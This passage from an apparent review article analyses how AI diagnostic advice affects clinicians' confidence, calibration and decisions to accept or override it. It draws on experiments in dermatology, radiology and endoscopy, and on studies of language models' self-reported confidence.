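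Individual participants' confidence may have changed even though the average held steady. Before they saw any advice, participants misdiagnosed these three images in 455 of 777 answers. The AI's advice must therefore have matched some participants' mistakes and contradicted other participants' correct diagnoses. If confidence rose in the first group and fell in the second, as it did among Maron's dermatologists, the two changes could have cancelled out. The published figures don't report confidence separately for these groups.

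### Separating the effect of advice from a second look

In the eardrum experiment, as in most of this research, everyone read the images first without the tool and then with it. This order is a particular problem for *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, in which ten radiology residents read mammograms of 223 breasts, then reassessed them four weeks later with an AI system's output. The residents could also see their earlier answers, and there was no control group.

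The residents changed their confidence about twice as often as their classification. Their confidence rose in 16.7% of readings and fell in 2.6%. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%. Exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Exact agreement is a strict test because the residents chose between five categories of suspicion. They improved more at separating suspicious breasts from the rest, which matters most for deciding on a biopsy. With the AI, they classed as suspicious 82.3% of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious, up from 72.0%. Some of the extra confidence may therefore have been justified. But the study compared the residents' answers with expert opinion rather than confirmed diagnoses, so it can't show whether they became better calibrated.

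In three-quarters of the readings where confidence changed, the classification stayed the same. The residents could choose from three reasons for these confidence-only changes: "trust in AI over initial judgment", the AI having highlighted something they had overlooked, or "other/unclear". They chose trust for 83.4% of them. This does not necessarily show excessive reliance, since a resident who felt surer because the AI agreed with them had no better option.

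The AI reported no findings in about two-thirds of readings. In many of these, it may have confirmed the residents' own view that the breast was normal, which could explain why their confidence rose much more often than it fell. Residents who began with low confidence also had more room to move up the scale, with or without AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem by varying whether participants viewed the videos with or without AI first. Twenty-two endoscopists, doctors who examine the digestive tract with a camera, watched 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They watched one block first without AI and then with it, and another block in the opposite order.

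The endoscopists' confidence rose when they had the AI's help only on the second viewing, and it fell when they had that help only on the first. If a second look alone raised confidence, confidence should have risen in both cases. This is the best evidence in these experiments that the presence of AI advice itself makes clinicians more confident.

The endoscopists' accuracy did not fall when they lost the AI's help. They may have remembered what it had shown them and still benefited from the advice, but become less sure without the display.

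Roser and colleagues also measured confidence when endoscopists reached a different diagnosis with AI than without it. When only the diagnosis with AI was right, confidence was higher with AI, at 4.23 on a scale from 0 to 9 compared with 3.44. When only the diagnosis without AI was right, confidence was still higher with AI, at 3.77 compared with 2.80, but there were only 31 such cases and this difference was not statistically significant. The endoscopists showed no clear sign of becoming less sure when they changed to a wrong diagnosis.

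### Better calibration in brain tumour scans

*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* reports the most encouraging results. Eleven consultant radiologists each viewed scans from 100 patients and predicted whether part of a tumour would appear bright if the patient were injected with contrast dye. They did this first without AI, then again within the same week with a model's prediction. The model was more accurate than the radiologists. With its help, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on cases that would show this brightness and cases that would not) rose from 69.8% to 74.3%.

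The radiologists' confidence in right answers rose from 7.09 to 7.61 out of 10, and their confidence in wrong answers fell from 6.39 to 6.12. The gap between the two roughly doubled, from 0.70 to 1.49 points. Maron's result was similar, with a gap that began at 6.5 points out of 100 and tripled.

The study also compared accuracy at different levels of confidence, which is closer to a true test of calibration. If a rating of 7 means a 70% chance of being right, accuracy should rise by 10 percentage points with each extra point of confidence. It rose by 5.1 percentage points without the model and by 10.5 with it, which is very close to the ideal.

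In this study, as in the mammography study, the radiologists always read the scans unaided first. Familiarity with the scans might have raised their confidence, but it less obviously explains why they became less confident in their wrong answers. That drop could also have come from a change in which answers were wrong. If a radiologist hesitantly gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one, the new error would lower average confidence in wrong answers, even if confidence in the old errors had not changed.

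The results of the brain tumour study also don't show what happened when the radiologist and the model made the same mistake. Maron and colleagues found that confidence in shared errors can rise while average confidence in wrong answers falls, so the brain tumour study could have had the same problem despite the improvement.

### When the same advice carries an AI label

The source of advice can affect confidence even when the advice is identical. For *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant reviewed eight chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis. The researchers attributed all the suggestions to an AI system for some participants and to an experienced radiologist for the others. They described both sources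 as performing as well as experts.

Radiologists who thought the advice came from AI were 0.32 points more confident in their final diagnosis, on a 7-point scale. Among the other physicians, the difference was 0.06 points and not statistically significant. The radiologists' accuracy did not differ reliably with the stated source of the advice.

Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may assume an AI reads images differently from a human, and so value its agreement more as confirmation. That would be sensible if the assumption were true, since agreement is stronger evidence when two sources make different errors. But the radiologists could not tell from the label which errors the supposed AI made.

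The effect is modest and somewhat uncertain. Each radiologist saw only one label, so some of the difference may reflect who was in each group. In the main analysis, which included all the physicians and accounted for each giving several answers, the label's effect on confidence narrowly missed statistical significance. All the advice was correct, so the experiment doesn't test whether an AI label makes radiologists more confident in wrong diagnoses.

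### Why wrong advice can seem to lower confidence

These findings seem to conflict with the 2026 scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, which describes two studies in which confidence was lower after incorrect advice. One, *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024), used chest X-rays, and the other used electrocardiograms. The review's one exception was about choosing antidepressants rather than making a diagnosis.

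The review excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, so it left out Maron's study of 12 dermatologists and the mammography, brain tumour and Barrett's oesophagus studies. It included the experiment by Micocci and colleagues but didn't count its confidence result, which would have been a second exception.

Most of the conflict disappears once we separate cases where the tool agreed with the clinician from cases where it disagreed. Maron's network was wrong in about 18 of every 100 cases. In ten of these, it contradicted a correct dermatologist, whose confidence fell by about 15 points. In the other eight, it confirmed an error, and confidence rose by 7.5 points. Across all 18, confidence fell by an average of about 5 points. A review could accurately report that wrong advice lowered confidence, even though confidence rose when the network confirmed an error.

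The average also depends on the clinicians' skill. With dermatologists' reactions unchanged, average confidence after wrong advice would stop falling if about two-thirds of that advice went to those who had already made the same mistake. Wrong advice is therefore less likely to lower average confidence when the images are difficult, because more clinicians will have made the tool's mistake before seeing its answer.

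Comparing confidence only after advice can also mislead when some images are harder than others. In the ear disease study, participants' mean confidence on images with wrong advice was 3.2 both before and after they saw the AI's answers, because those images were harder. Their mean confidence after right advice was 4.3, so a comparison of only the scores after advice would wrongly suggest that wrong advice had lowered their confidence.

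Studies may also measure confidence in the advice rather than the diagnosis. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, advanced radiology residents had a median confidence of 1 in the discordant estimates, compared with 3 for residents early in training. The advanced residents were also more confident than the others in the concordant estimates, so they seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad.

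The Medical Republic's *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?* quotes researchers who found that physicians often relied on inaccurate advice even though they felt less confident about it.

### Which findings depend on the tool

Neither skin experiment tested a current tool. Maron's network could only distinguish melanomas from moles, and it was wrong about 18% of the time on images from the archive that supplied its training data. Micocci and colleagues didn't test a working system and chose the AI's errors themselves. The experiments therefore can't show how accurate doctors would be with a current tool, or how often it would agree with their wrong diagnoses.

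Whether clinicians' confidence rises or falls should depend less on the tool's true accuracy than on whether its suggestion agrees with their own view. Clinicians don't know whether a particular suggestion is right when they see it, so they can react only to whether it matches their view, how convincing it looks and what they believe about its source. A more accurate tool would not by itself remove their tendency to become surer after agreement. The size of the change could still differ, especially if clinicians have heard that the tool is more accurate or if the tool displays reasons for its suggestions.

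Whether the change in confidence is justified depends heavily on the tool's accuracy. Suppose the dermatologists reacted as they did in Maron's experiment, but the network was right 95% of the time and its errors were independent of theirs. An agreed diagnosis would be right about 97% of the time, so a confidence of 79% would be far too low if we take the ratings as percentages. If the network were right only 60% of the time, an agreed diagnosis would be right about 74% of the time, and the same 79% would be slightly too high. False confirmation would occur in under 2% of cases with the better network and 14% with the worse one.

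## Whether confidence helps clinicians accept or override advice

When a tool contradicts a clinician, confidence is a useful guide only if the clinicians who keep their original answer are mostly those who were right. In *Do physicians value decision support?*, Dreiseitl and Binder (2005) ran an early experiment on such disagreements. Fifty-two dermatologists each rated how malignant 25 skin lesions looked and recommended whether to remove them. They then saw a system's rating and recommendation and could revise their own.

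The dermatologists changed their diagnosis in 24% of the cases where the system disagreed with them. They were significantly less likely to follow the system when they were initially confident, and those with more experience were slightly less likely to change. Whether the system recommended removing the lesion or leaving it made no detectable difference.

Confidence made these dermatologists harder to persuade. That helped them reject bad advice if they were mostly right when confident, but it also led them to reject good advice if they were often wrong. To find out which happened, researchers have to sort the disagreements by whether the dermatologist or the advice was right.

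### Who was right when dermatologists held firm

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, sorted disagreements in this way. They asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 skin lesions by moving a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign". The dermatologists then saw a simulated AI's answer on the same kind of scale and could move their slider again. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, but not that the researchers had made it wrong on five randomly chosen lesions.

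| First answers | Cases | Dermatologist ended up right | Dermatologist ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI right | 1,384 | 139 (10.0%) | 1,245 (90.0%) |
| Only the dermatologist right | 569 | 487 (85.6%) | 82 (14.4%) |

The study's two measures of reliance come from this table. Dermatologists who were wrong adopted correct advice 10.0% of the time (relative AI reliance). When they were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 85.6% of the time (relative self-reliance).

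The two figures need to be read together, because a doctor can score 100% on either one without judging the advice at all. A doctor who ignores all advice scores 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second, and one who follows all advice scores the reverse. A doctor who switches at random in 30% of disagreements scores 30% and 70%. Each pair adds up to 100%, so only a total above 100% suggests that a doctor can tell good advice from bad, and the dermatologists' total was 95.6%.

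Their high self-reliance therefore seems to reflect a general reluctance to change their minds. In these cases, their initial judgment was right only 28% of the time when they kept it (1,732 cases), compared with 37% of the time when they changed it (221 cases).

The scoring makes the last comparison uncertain. The researchers counted any answer between 41 and 60 on the slider as wrong, so a dermatologist who began with a right answer and became undecided was scored as wrong. Some first answers scored as wrong were also only hesitant. Even so, the dermatologists missed a large opportunity to improve. The AI was right in 79% of cases, while they were right in 64% before its advice and 65% after it.

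Küper and colleagues nevertheless report that the dermatologists relied more on right advice than on wrong advice. They measured reliance as how far each dermatologist moved the slider towards the AI's answer, as a share of the distance between the dermatologist's first answer and the AI's. For example, a move from 40 to 50 when the AI's answer is 80 scores 0.25. This measure includes cases where the dermatologist and the AI already agreed, and the difference in reliance between right and wrong advice was very small (0.1 standard deviations).

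Other dermatologists have been more open to advice. The dermatologists in Maron's study, who had been told much the same about their network's accuracy, kept 61% of their right answers when the network was wrong. The published accuracies imply that they accepted about 46% of its right advice, if they never changed an answer that the network had confirmed. These rates add up to about 107%, which suggests a little discernment, since the total would be 100% if they had accepted right and wrong advice equally often.

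In Küper's study, dermatologists who trusted the AI more accepted more of its right advice but also gave up more of their own right answers, so trust did not help them tell right advice from wrong. More experienced dermatologists did less of both. They also tended to be more confident, although they were not detectably more accurate.

More confident dermatologists were more accurate and kept more of their correct answers, and the researchers found no significant link between confidence and accepting correct advice. They conclude that high confidence need not do harm. However, the dermatologists accepted so little correct advice that confidence could hardly have reduced it further. The researchers also inferred confidence from how close the slider was to either end, as Dreiseitl and Binder had done. When a dermatologist was confident and correct, the slider therefore started further from the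 point where the answer became wrong, so the same shift in opinion was less likely to count as abandoning the answer. The correlations also compare different dermatologists, so they don't show whether each one held firm in the cases where they should have.

### Endoscopists and how sure the tool seemed

Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, compared confidence and changes of diagnosis case by case. Twenty-one endoscopists watched 504 short videos of bowel growths and judged whether each was an adenoma, a type that can turn into cancer. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same growths again with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. The correct diagnoses came from laboratory examination of the tissue.

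The endoscopists' accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%. Correct advice from the AI multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, and wrong advice multiplied them by 0.54. For an endoscopist who would be right 75% of the time alone, correct advice would raise accuracy to about 91%, and wrong advice would lower it to about 62%.

The endoscopists therefore responded more to correct advice than to incorrect advice, though the difference looks smaller in percentage points than in odds. The AI condition also came second for every endoscopist, so practice may have exaggerated the benefit of correct advice and hidden some of the harm of incorrect advice.

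The endoscopists rated their own confidence each time. In the second session, they also rated how confident the AI seemed. The AI displayed no confidence score, but its diagnosis could change from one frame to the next, and the endoscopists apparently took a steady diagnosis as a sign of confidence.

| Level of confidence | Very low | Low | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopist right without AI, by own confidence | 64% | 69% | 81% | 85% |
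| Endoscopist right with AI, by own confidence | 54% | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| AI right, by how confident it seemed | 67% | 72% | 86% | 91% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, by own confidence without AI | 70% | 74% | 67% | 60% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, by how confident it seemed | 28% | 44% | 83% | 89% |

The first three rows are encouraging. Endoscopists had a fair idea of when they were right and when the AI was right. Their confidence also separated right from wrong answers better with the AI than without it. With the AI, they made 79% of their diagnoses with high or very high confidence, up from 71%, but confident errors fell slightly, from about 13 to 11 in every 100 diagnoses.

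The last two rows cover growths where the endoscopist's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Endoscopists who were very confident switched somewhat less often than those with low confidence. The AI's apparent confidence made a much larger difference, about 60 percentage points. Reverberi and colleagues think the endoscopists were sensibly weighing the two opinions by their reliability.

The comparison probably exaggerates the influence of the AI's confidence. Endoscopists rated the AI's confidence while making their final diagnosis, and accepting its answer might have led them to rate it as more confident. They had rated their own confidence weeks earlier and might not have felt equally sure on the second viewing. People also tend to change hesitant answers when they return to a case, even without advice, so some of the extra switching when their own confidence was low may have had nothing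 to do with the AI.

The ten expert endoscopists were less selective than the eleven non-experts about which advice they followed. Wrong advice reduced the experts' odds of a correct diagnosis to 0.45 times their unaided odds, compared with 0.63 times for non-experts. Overconfidence is an unlikely explanation, because the experts were less confident on average. The researchers suggest that experts were more willing to accept a mistaken "adenoma" because missing a real one is worse. The override rule based on the chances of being right treats both errors as equally bad, so some decisions it classes as poor reliance may be clinically sound.

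*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a mammogram experiment in which experience partly protected radiologists from wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read images with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

### Optional advice with planted errors

A clinician who is free to ignore a tool might consult it only when unsure, and so avoid some of its errors. Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan under roughly these conditions in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, other resources or both.

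Half of the physicians had access to recommendations with errors planted in three of the six vignettes, and the other half had access to recommendations without planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% |

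The reasoning score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. After statistical adjustment, the planted errors lowered the score by 14.0 points and the accuracy of the top diagnosis by 18.3 points.

These averages include three vignettes for which both groups received sound advice. If physicians in the second group did as well as the first group on those three, they scored only about 62% on the vignettes with planted errors, almost 30 points below the first group. They may also have done slightly worse on the sound vignettes, if the errors made them wary of good advice, but the harm was probably concentrated where the advice was wrong.

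Making the tool optional gave some protection, because physicians who didn't open a recommendation couldn't be misled by it. But enough physicians accepted its incorrect recommendations to cause substantial damage. Deciding when to consult the tool is a different skill from judging its advice, and Westbrook's experiment suggested that those who most need advice may be the least able to spot its mistakes.

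The trial can't show whether that happened, because its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), lists the reasoning score and the final-diagnosis score as outcomes, but not confidence. Without confidence ratings, readers can't tell whether physicians consulted ChatGPT in the cases they doubted, or whether those who rejected the planted errors were the confident ones. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not that a tool with errors is worse than no tool. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes the same group's later test of a nudge against uncritical acceptance.

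### Whether calibrated people gain more

If confidence guides the use of advice, people with well-calibrated confidence should gain more from a tool than others who are equally accurate. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* by asking online participants to judge from photographs whether people were over 21. The "ABCs" are ability (accuracy without AI), beliefs (people's estimates of their chance of being right) and calibration (measured by the absolute gap between a person's average confidence and their accuracy).

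People with low ability gained more from AI because they had more errors to correct. Among people of equal ability, those with better calibration gained more, so the largest gains went to people who were poor at the task and knew it. Caplin and colleagues estimate that, without miscalibration, AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak performers nearly twice as much.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Daniel Martin, a member of that team, looked for the same pattern among clinicians. He reanalysed an experiment in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. A judgement counted as right if it matched the view of five expert radiologists. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it.

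Martin related each radiologist's gain from AI to their accuracy and calibration on other patients' X-rays. If the same X-ray were used for both, an unlucky reading without AI would make the radiologist look less able and the benefit of AI look larger.

| Radiologists who scored one standard deviation higher on | Difference in gain from AI, each trait analysed alone | Difference in gain, both traits analysed together |
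|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | −0.34 points | −0.69 points |
| Calibration | −0.01 points | +0.49 points |

Calibration was unrelated to how much radiologists gained from the AI until Martin controlled for accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, those with smaller gaps between confidence and accuracy gained more. This advantage was hidden at first because better-calibrated radiologists were usually also more accurate, so they had fewer errors for the AI to correct. Based on the figures, accuracy and calibration appear to have been correlated at roughly 0.7.

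The half-point difference is small, but so was the average benefit of AI. The model predicts that a radiologist of average accuracy gains about one point from AI if their calibration is one standard deviation above the mean, and almost nothing if it is one standard deviation below.

The result also depends somewhat on how the data are analysed. It held among the 68 radiologists who read the same patients' X-rays with and without AI. It narrowly missed statistical significance when Martin gave every radiologist equal weight (p = 0.054), and was not significant with a different measure of calibration (p = 0.24). The estimates consistently suggested larger gains for better-calibrated radiologists, but some were too imprecise to rule out no relationship.

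This is an association, as Martin stresses, so it doesn't show that improving a radiologist's calibration would increase the benefit of AI. Careful radiologists might be both better calibrated and better at using advice.

Martin's results also do not show that radiologists knew which suggestions to accept. Good average calibration could help them decide how much to rely on the tool in general, but they would need discrimination to choose well between accepting and overriding in a particular case, and Martin did not test discrimination.

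*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) comes closer to testing cause and effect, though its participants were not clinicians. Some of them went through a procedure to calibrate their self-confidence, and others did not. When their first answer differed from the AI's, participants in the calibrated group more often chose the answer with the higher confidence. Their final answers were also more accurate than the AI's alone, while the other group's were not. But the calibrated group's first answers were already right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI, so better use of advice doesn't fully explain why they outperformed the AI.

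### How doctors check themselves and the tool

To find out what happens when clinicians and AI disagree, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, asked 68 novices (medical students and early-career doctors) and 12 experienced radiologists to think aloud while making diagnoses. Participants used lung scans and measurements to decide whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung condition. Each diagnosed one patient without AI, one with correct AI advice and one with incorrect advice. The researchers told them that the AI was 90% accurate, although half of its advice in the study was wrong.

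In the main group of 47 novices, 77% were right without advice, 90% with right advice and 55% with wrong advice. Of the 44 who noticed the wrong advice, 36 had first leaned towards the right diagnosis, but only 24 gave it as their final answer. At least a third of those 36 therefore abandoned the right diagnosis on the AI's advice.

Jussupow and colleagues distinguish self-monitoring, in which physicians assess their own reasoning, from system-monitoring, in which they assess the AI's. Some physicians did neither in any depth and simply compared how much they believed in themselves with how much they believed in the AI. One novice said, "if in doubt, I would trust the AI." Others kept their own view and ignored the advice without looking at the data again.

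Physicians who did go back to the data often looked only for evidence that favored one answer. Some retraced the steps that had led to their first diagnosis, which tended to confirm it. Others searched for findings that would support the AI. One had seen signs of COPD but settled on emphysema, a kind of lung damage that can be part of COPD, because it seemed to fit the AI's answer of "no COPD". Others looked for reasons the AI might have failed. One wrongly concluded that the software had displayed the scan incorrectly.

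The physicians who responded well to both right and wrong advice examined their own reasoning and the AI's. They went back to the scan and looked for evidence on each side before deciding.

| What the physician did | Average confidence in the final diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Reached a diagnosis from the data, and the AI agreed | 3.47 |
| Found a reason to dismiss the AI's advice | 3.34 |
| Checked both their own reasoning and the AI's | 3.30 |
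| Looked for data to support the AI | 2.80 |
| Rechecked only their own reasoning | 2.13 |
| Followed the AI without checking | 1.81 |

Physicians who explained away the AI's advice were as confident as those who weighed both sides, so high confidence after an override is not good evidence that the physician considered the advice carefully. An invented explanation can satisfy a physician as much as a real check. Low confidence was more informative, since physicians who followed the AI without checking were the least sure, and many of them wanted to ask a human expert. But the groups were small, and the researchers assigned physicians to them by interpreting what the physicians said.

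Experienced radiologists used the same strategies as novices, but in different proportions. They ignored contradictory advice more often, even when it was right. When the advice was wrong, they did more to check the data, but some still adjusted their diagnosis to fit it. Their accuracy with advice did not differ detectably from the novices', but the study had only 12 radiologists and could have missed a large difference.

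The order also affected how firmly physicians held their view. In a second version of the experiment, physicians made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and they ignored the AI's much more often. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes physicians deferring more when they saw an AI's recommendation first. Rosenbacke and colleagues advise deciding first, but this may make good advice easier to dismiss.

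### Protection against bad advice, or resistance to good advice

Clinicians who keep their own answers when they are confident will reject more bad advice than good only if those answers are more accurate than the tool's. Endoscopists were right in 85% of the diagnoses they made with very high confidence, and the AI was right about 85% of the time when it gave a clear answer. If their errors were independent, each would be right in about half of the disagreements at that level of confidence, so endoscopists who always kept their own diagnoses would reject good advice about as often as bad.

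With the same endoscopists and a different tool, the balance would change.

| Accuracy of the tool | Very confident endoscopist right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 70% | 71% |
| 85% | 51% |
| 95% | 23% |

Confidence that protects clinicians from a weak tool's mistakes can also make them reject a strong tool's advice, even if they judge their own accuracy perfectly.

Dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues knew roughly how accurate the AI was but hardly acted on that knowledge. When they and the AI disagreed and one side was right, it was the AI 71% of the time, yet the dermatologists kept their original answer in 89% of these disagreements. Rejecting good advice was clearly a larger problem there than accepting bad advice. Participants in the nephrology trial were more receptive but still did not adopt about half of GPT-5's useful corrections.

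Among the novices who diagnosed COPD, too little confidence was the more visible problem. Many had reached the right diagnosis but gave it up because they trusted the AI more than themselves. More confidence would have protected them from the wrong advice, but it would also have made them slower to accept the AI's corrections unless their confidence rose mainly when they were right.

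## Attempts to improve calibration and the use of advice

It is fairly easy to change how much advice clinicians accept, but harder to make them accept more correct advice without also accepting more incorrect advice. It is also harder to make them more confident in their correct diagnoses without making them more confident in their errors.

### Asking clinicians to judge the tool

Clinicians may accept a bad suggestion because they don't question it, so one remedy is to ask them whether the tool is right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 physicians in Japan. The tool, AI Monshin, has patients answer about 20 questions on a tablet in the waiting room, then gives the doctor a summary and a list of ten possible diagnoses. The physicians read these for 20 cases based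 on real patients and had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. Half of the lists contained the right diagnosis. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether they thought the list contained it.

These physicians diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the ten who did not have to judge the lists. With so few physicians, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the results are compatible with anything from a harm of about 13 percentage points to a benefit of about 4.

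| | Right diagnosis on the list | Right diagnosis missing |
|---|---|---|
| Physician said it was on the list | 87 | 64 |
| Physician said it was not | 13 | 36 |

The judgements were right 61.5% of the time. Physicians said yes in 151 of 200 cases, so they recognised most of the good lists but also approved most of the bad ones. A "no" was right more often than a "yes" (73% of the time versus 58%).

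Physicians made the right diagnosis in 54.5% of the cases where they correctly judged whether the list contained it, and in 20.8% of those where they misjudged this. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that more precise judgements might therefore improve diagnosis. But a list that contains the right diagnosis makes a case easier, whatever the physician thinks of the list, and the two sets of cases differed greatly in how often the list contained it. Because physicians usually thought it did, most of their correct judgements (87 of 123) were about lists that contained the right diagnosis, and most of their incorrect ones (64 of 77) were about lists that did not.

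This could explain the whole difference. Suppose physicians were right in 72% of cases when the list contained the diagnosis and 11% when it did not, and their judgement of the list had no effect. They would then have been right in 54% of the cases where they judged the list correctly and 21% of the others, almost exactly the real figures. The researchers' statistical model adjusted for how common and how typical each disease was, but not for whether the list contained it. Knowledge could also produce this pattern, since a physician who recognises appendicitis can look for it on the list and will usually judge the list correctly. The comparison between the two groups of physicians avoids both problems, and it showed no benefit.

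Judging the lists may even have increased physicians' trust in them. When asked afterwards how accurate the tool was, physicians who had judged the lists typically said 72.5% and the others said 45%, though this difference was not statistically significant. The tool's actual accuracy was 50%. The physicians never learned which of their judgements were right, so they had little chance to correct an inflated opinion of the tool. In their next trial, the researchers plan to tell physicians the tool's accuracy beforehand and warn them when they trust it too much or too little.

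### Showing how reliable the tool is

The override rule requires clinicians to compare a tool's overall accuracy with their own, which they can do if they know the tool's accuracy. The dermatologists in the experiment by Küper and colleagues knew this figure but hardly acted on it. Overall accuracy also doesn't reveal which suggestions are wrong. Clinicians need a rating for each case to judge that, and the obvious source is the tool's own confidence.

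Maron's melanoma network shows that this can work, since its confidence was much lower when it and the dermatologist made the same error than when both were right. Language models usually report confidence differently, by stating a number when asked. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams, then asked each model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

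The average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels was about 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 and 13 points for GPT-4o. More accurate models were not always better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy, at 90.4%, but ranked fifth of six on calibration because it was overconfident. The gap also varied by subject, from 4 points for questions about skin to 14 for social and preventive medicine, although the researchers did not check whether some subjects had harder questions.

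A model that always gives the same confidence rating can be well calibrated, like Doctor A in the first example, but its ratings won't help a clinician find its errors. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) found that three models' confidence varied little from case to case when they diagnosed photographs patients had taken of their own skin. The models' mean confidence in their first diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5. Their ratings were also almost unrelated to dermatologists' confidence about the same photographs, with correlations of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.18.

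The models were also overconfident. When GPT-4o-mini gave a diagnosis the top rating of 5, at least one of three dermatologists had listed that diagnosis only 47% of the time. For Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the three models, the figure was 67%. These figures measure agreement with the dermatologists rather than accuracy, and the dermatologists often disagreed with each other. The researchers chose low- and mid-priced models, so more expensive ones may do better.

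Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) retrained two small models that answer questions about medical images. One method was to show the model the same question with the image blacked out, so that it learned to lower its confidence when it had less evidence. Across three tests, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy for one of the models, MedGemma, fell from 42 points to 16.

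On the hardest test, the gap between MedGemma's confidence and its accuracy fell from 66 points to 18. Its confidence now better reflected that it was usually wrong on such questions, but was still no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A clinician could use it to decide how far to trust the model on hard cases in general, but not which suggestions to accept.

A rating can also come from outside the model. For example, a system could give several other models the same case and show a green light if they support the suggestion and a red light if they don't. The group that ran the trial of planted errors in ChatGPT's advice has since tested a nudge against accepting advice uncritically, and a warning light is one form such a nudge can take.

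Suppose the tool is right 82% of the time, and the light turns red for 60% of its wrong suggestions and 10% of its right ones. In 1,000 cases, the light would be red 190 times, and the suggestion would be wrong in 108 of them (57%). It would be green 810 times, and the suggestion would be wrong in 72 of them (9%). That would be a real help, but physicians would now see those 72 errors marked green. More errors would be marked green if the models all made the same mistakes, for instance because a misleading opening complaint leads them all to the same wrong diagnosis. A trial of a warning light has to report results for right and wrong advice separately, because a light that only made physicians warier of all advice would look like a success if the trial contained enough planted errors.

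### Explanations

Explanations meant to help people check a tool's reasoning may only make its answer more persuasive. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. The 27 participants solved visual puzzles rather than medical cases. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the AI.

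| | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer made participants more accurate but no more confident, while the explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

The result was different when Cohen and colleagues gave 80 other people logic questions from a law school admission test. Those who saw a language model's explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. They also corrected more of its errors (47.5% against 27.5%). One likely reason is that readers can check a verbal argument step by step against the question more easily than they can check a description of a visual pattern. If so, explanations that refer to facts clinicians can verify should help them most.

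Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of skin diagnoses on lay people and physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanomas or harmless moles, with help from an AI that was right in ten of every twelve cases.

| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
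|---|---|---|
| Answer and the AI's confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations made lay people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. This still raised their overall accuracy, because the AI was usually right. Compared with the answer alone, a written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. On these figures, explanations would improve overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 58% of the time. But they did not help lay people notice the AI's errors, and when the AI was wrong, lay people's confidence matched their accuracy less well.

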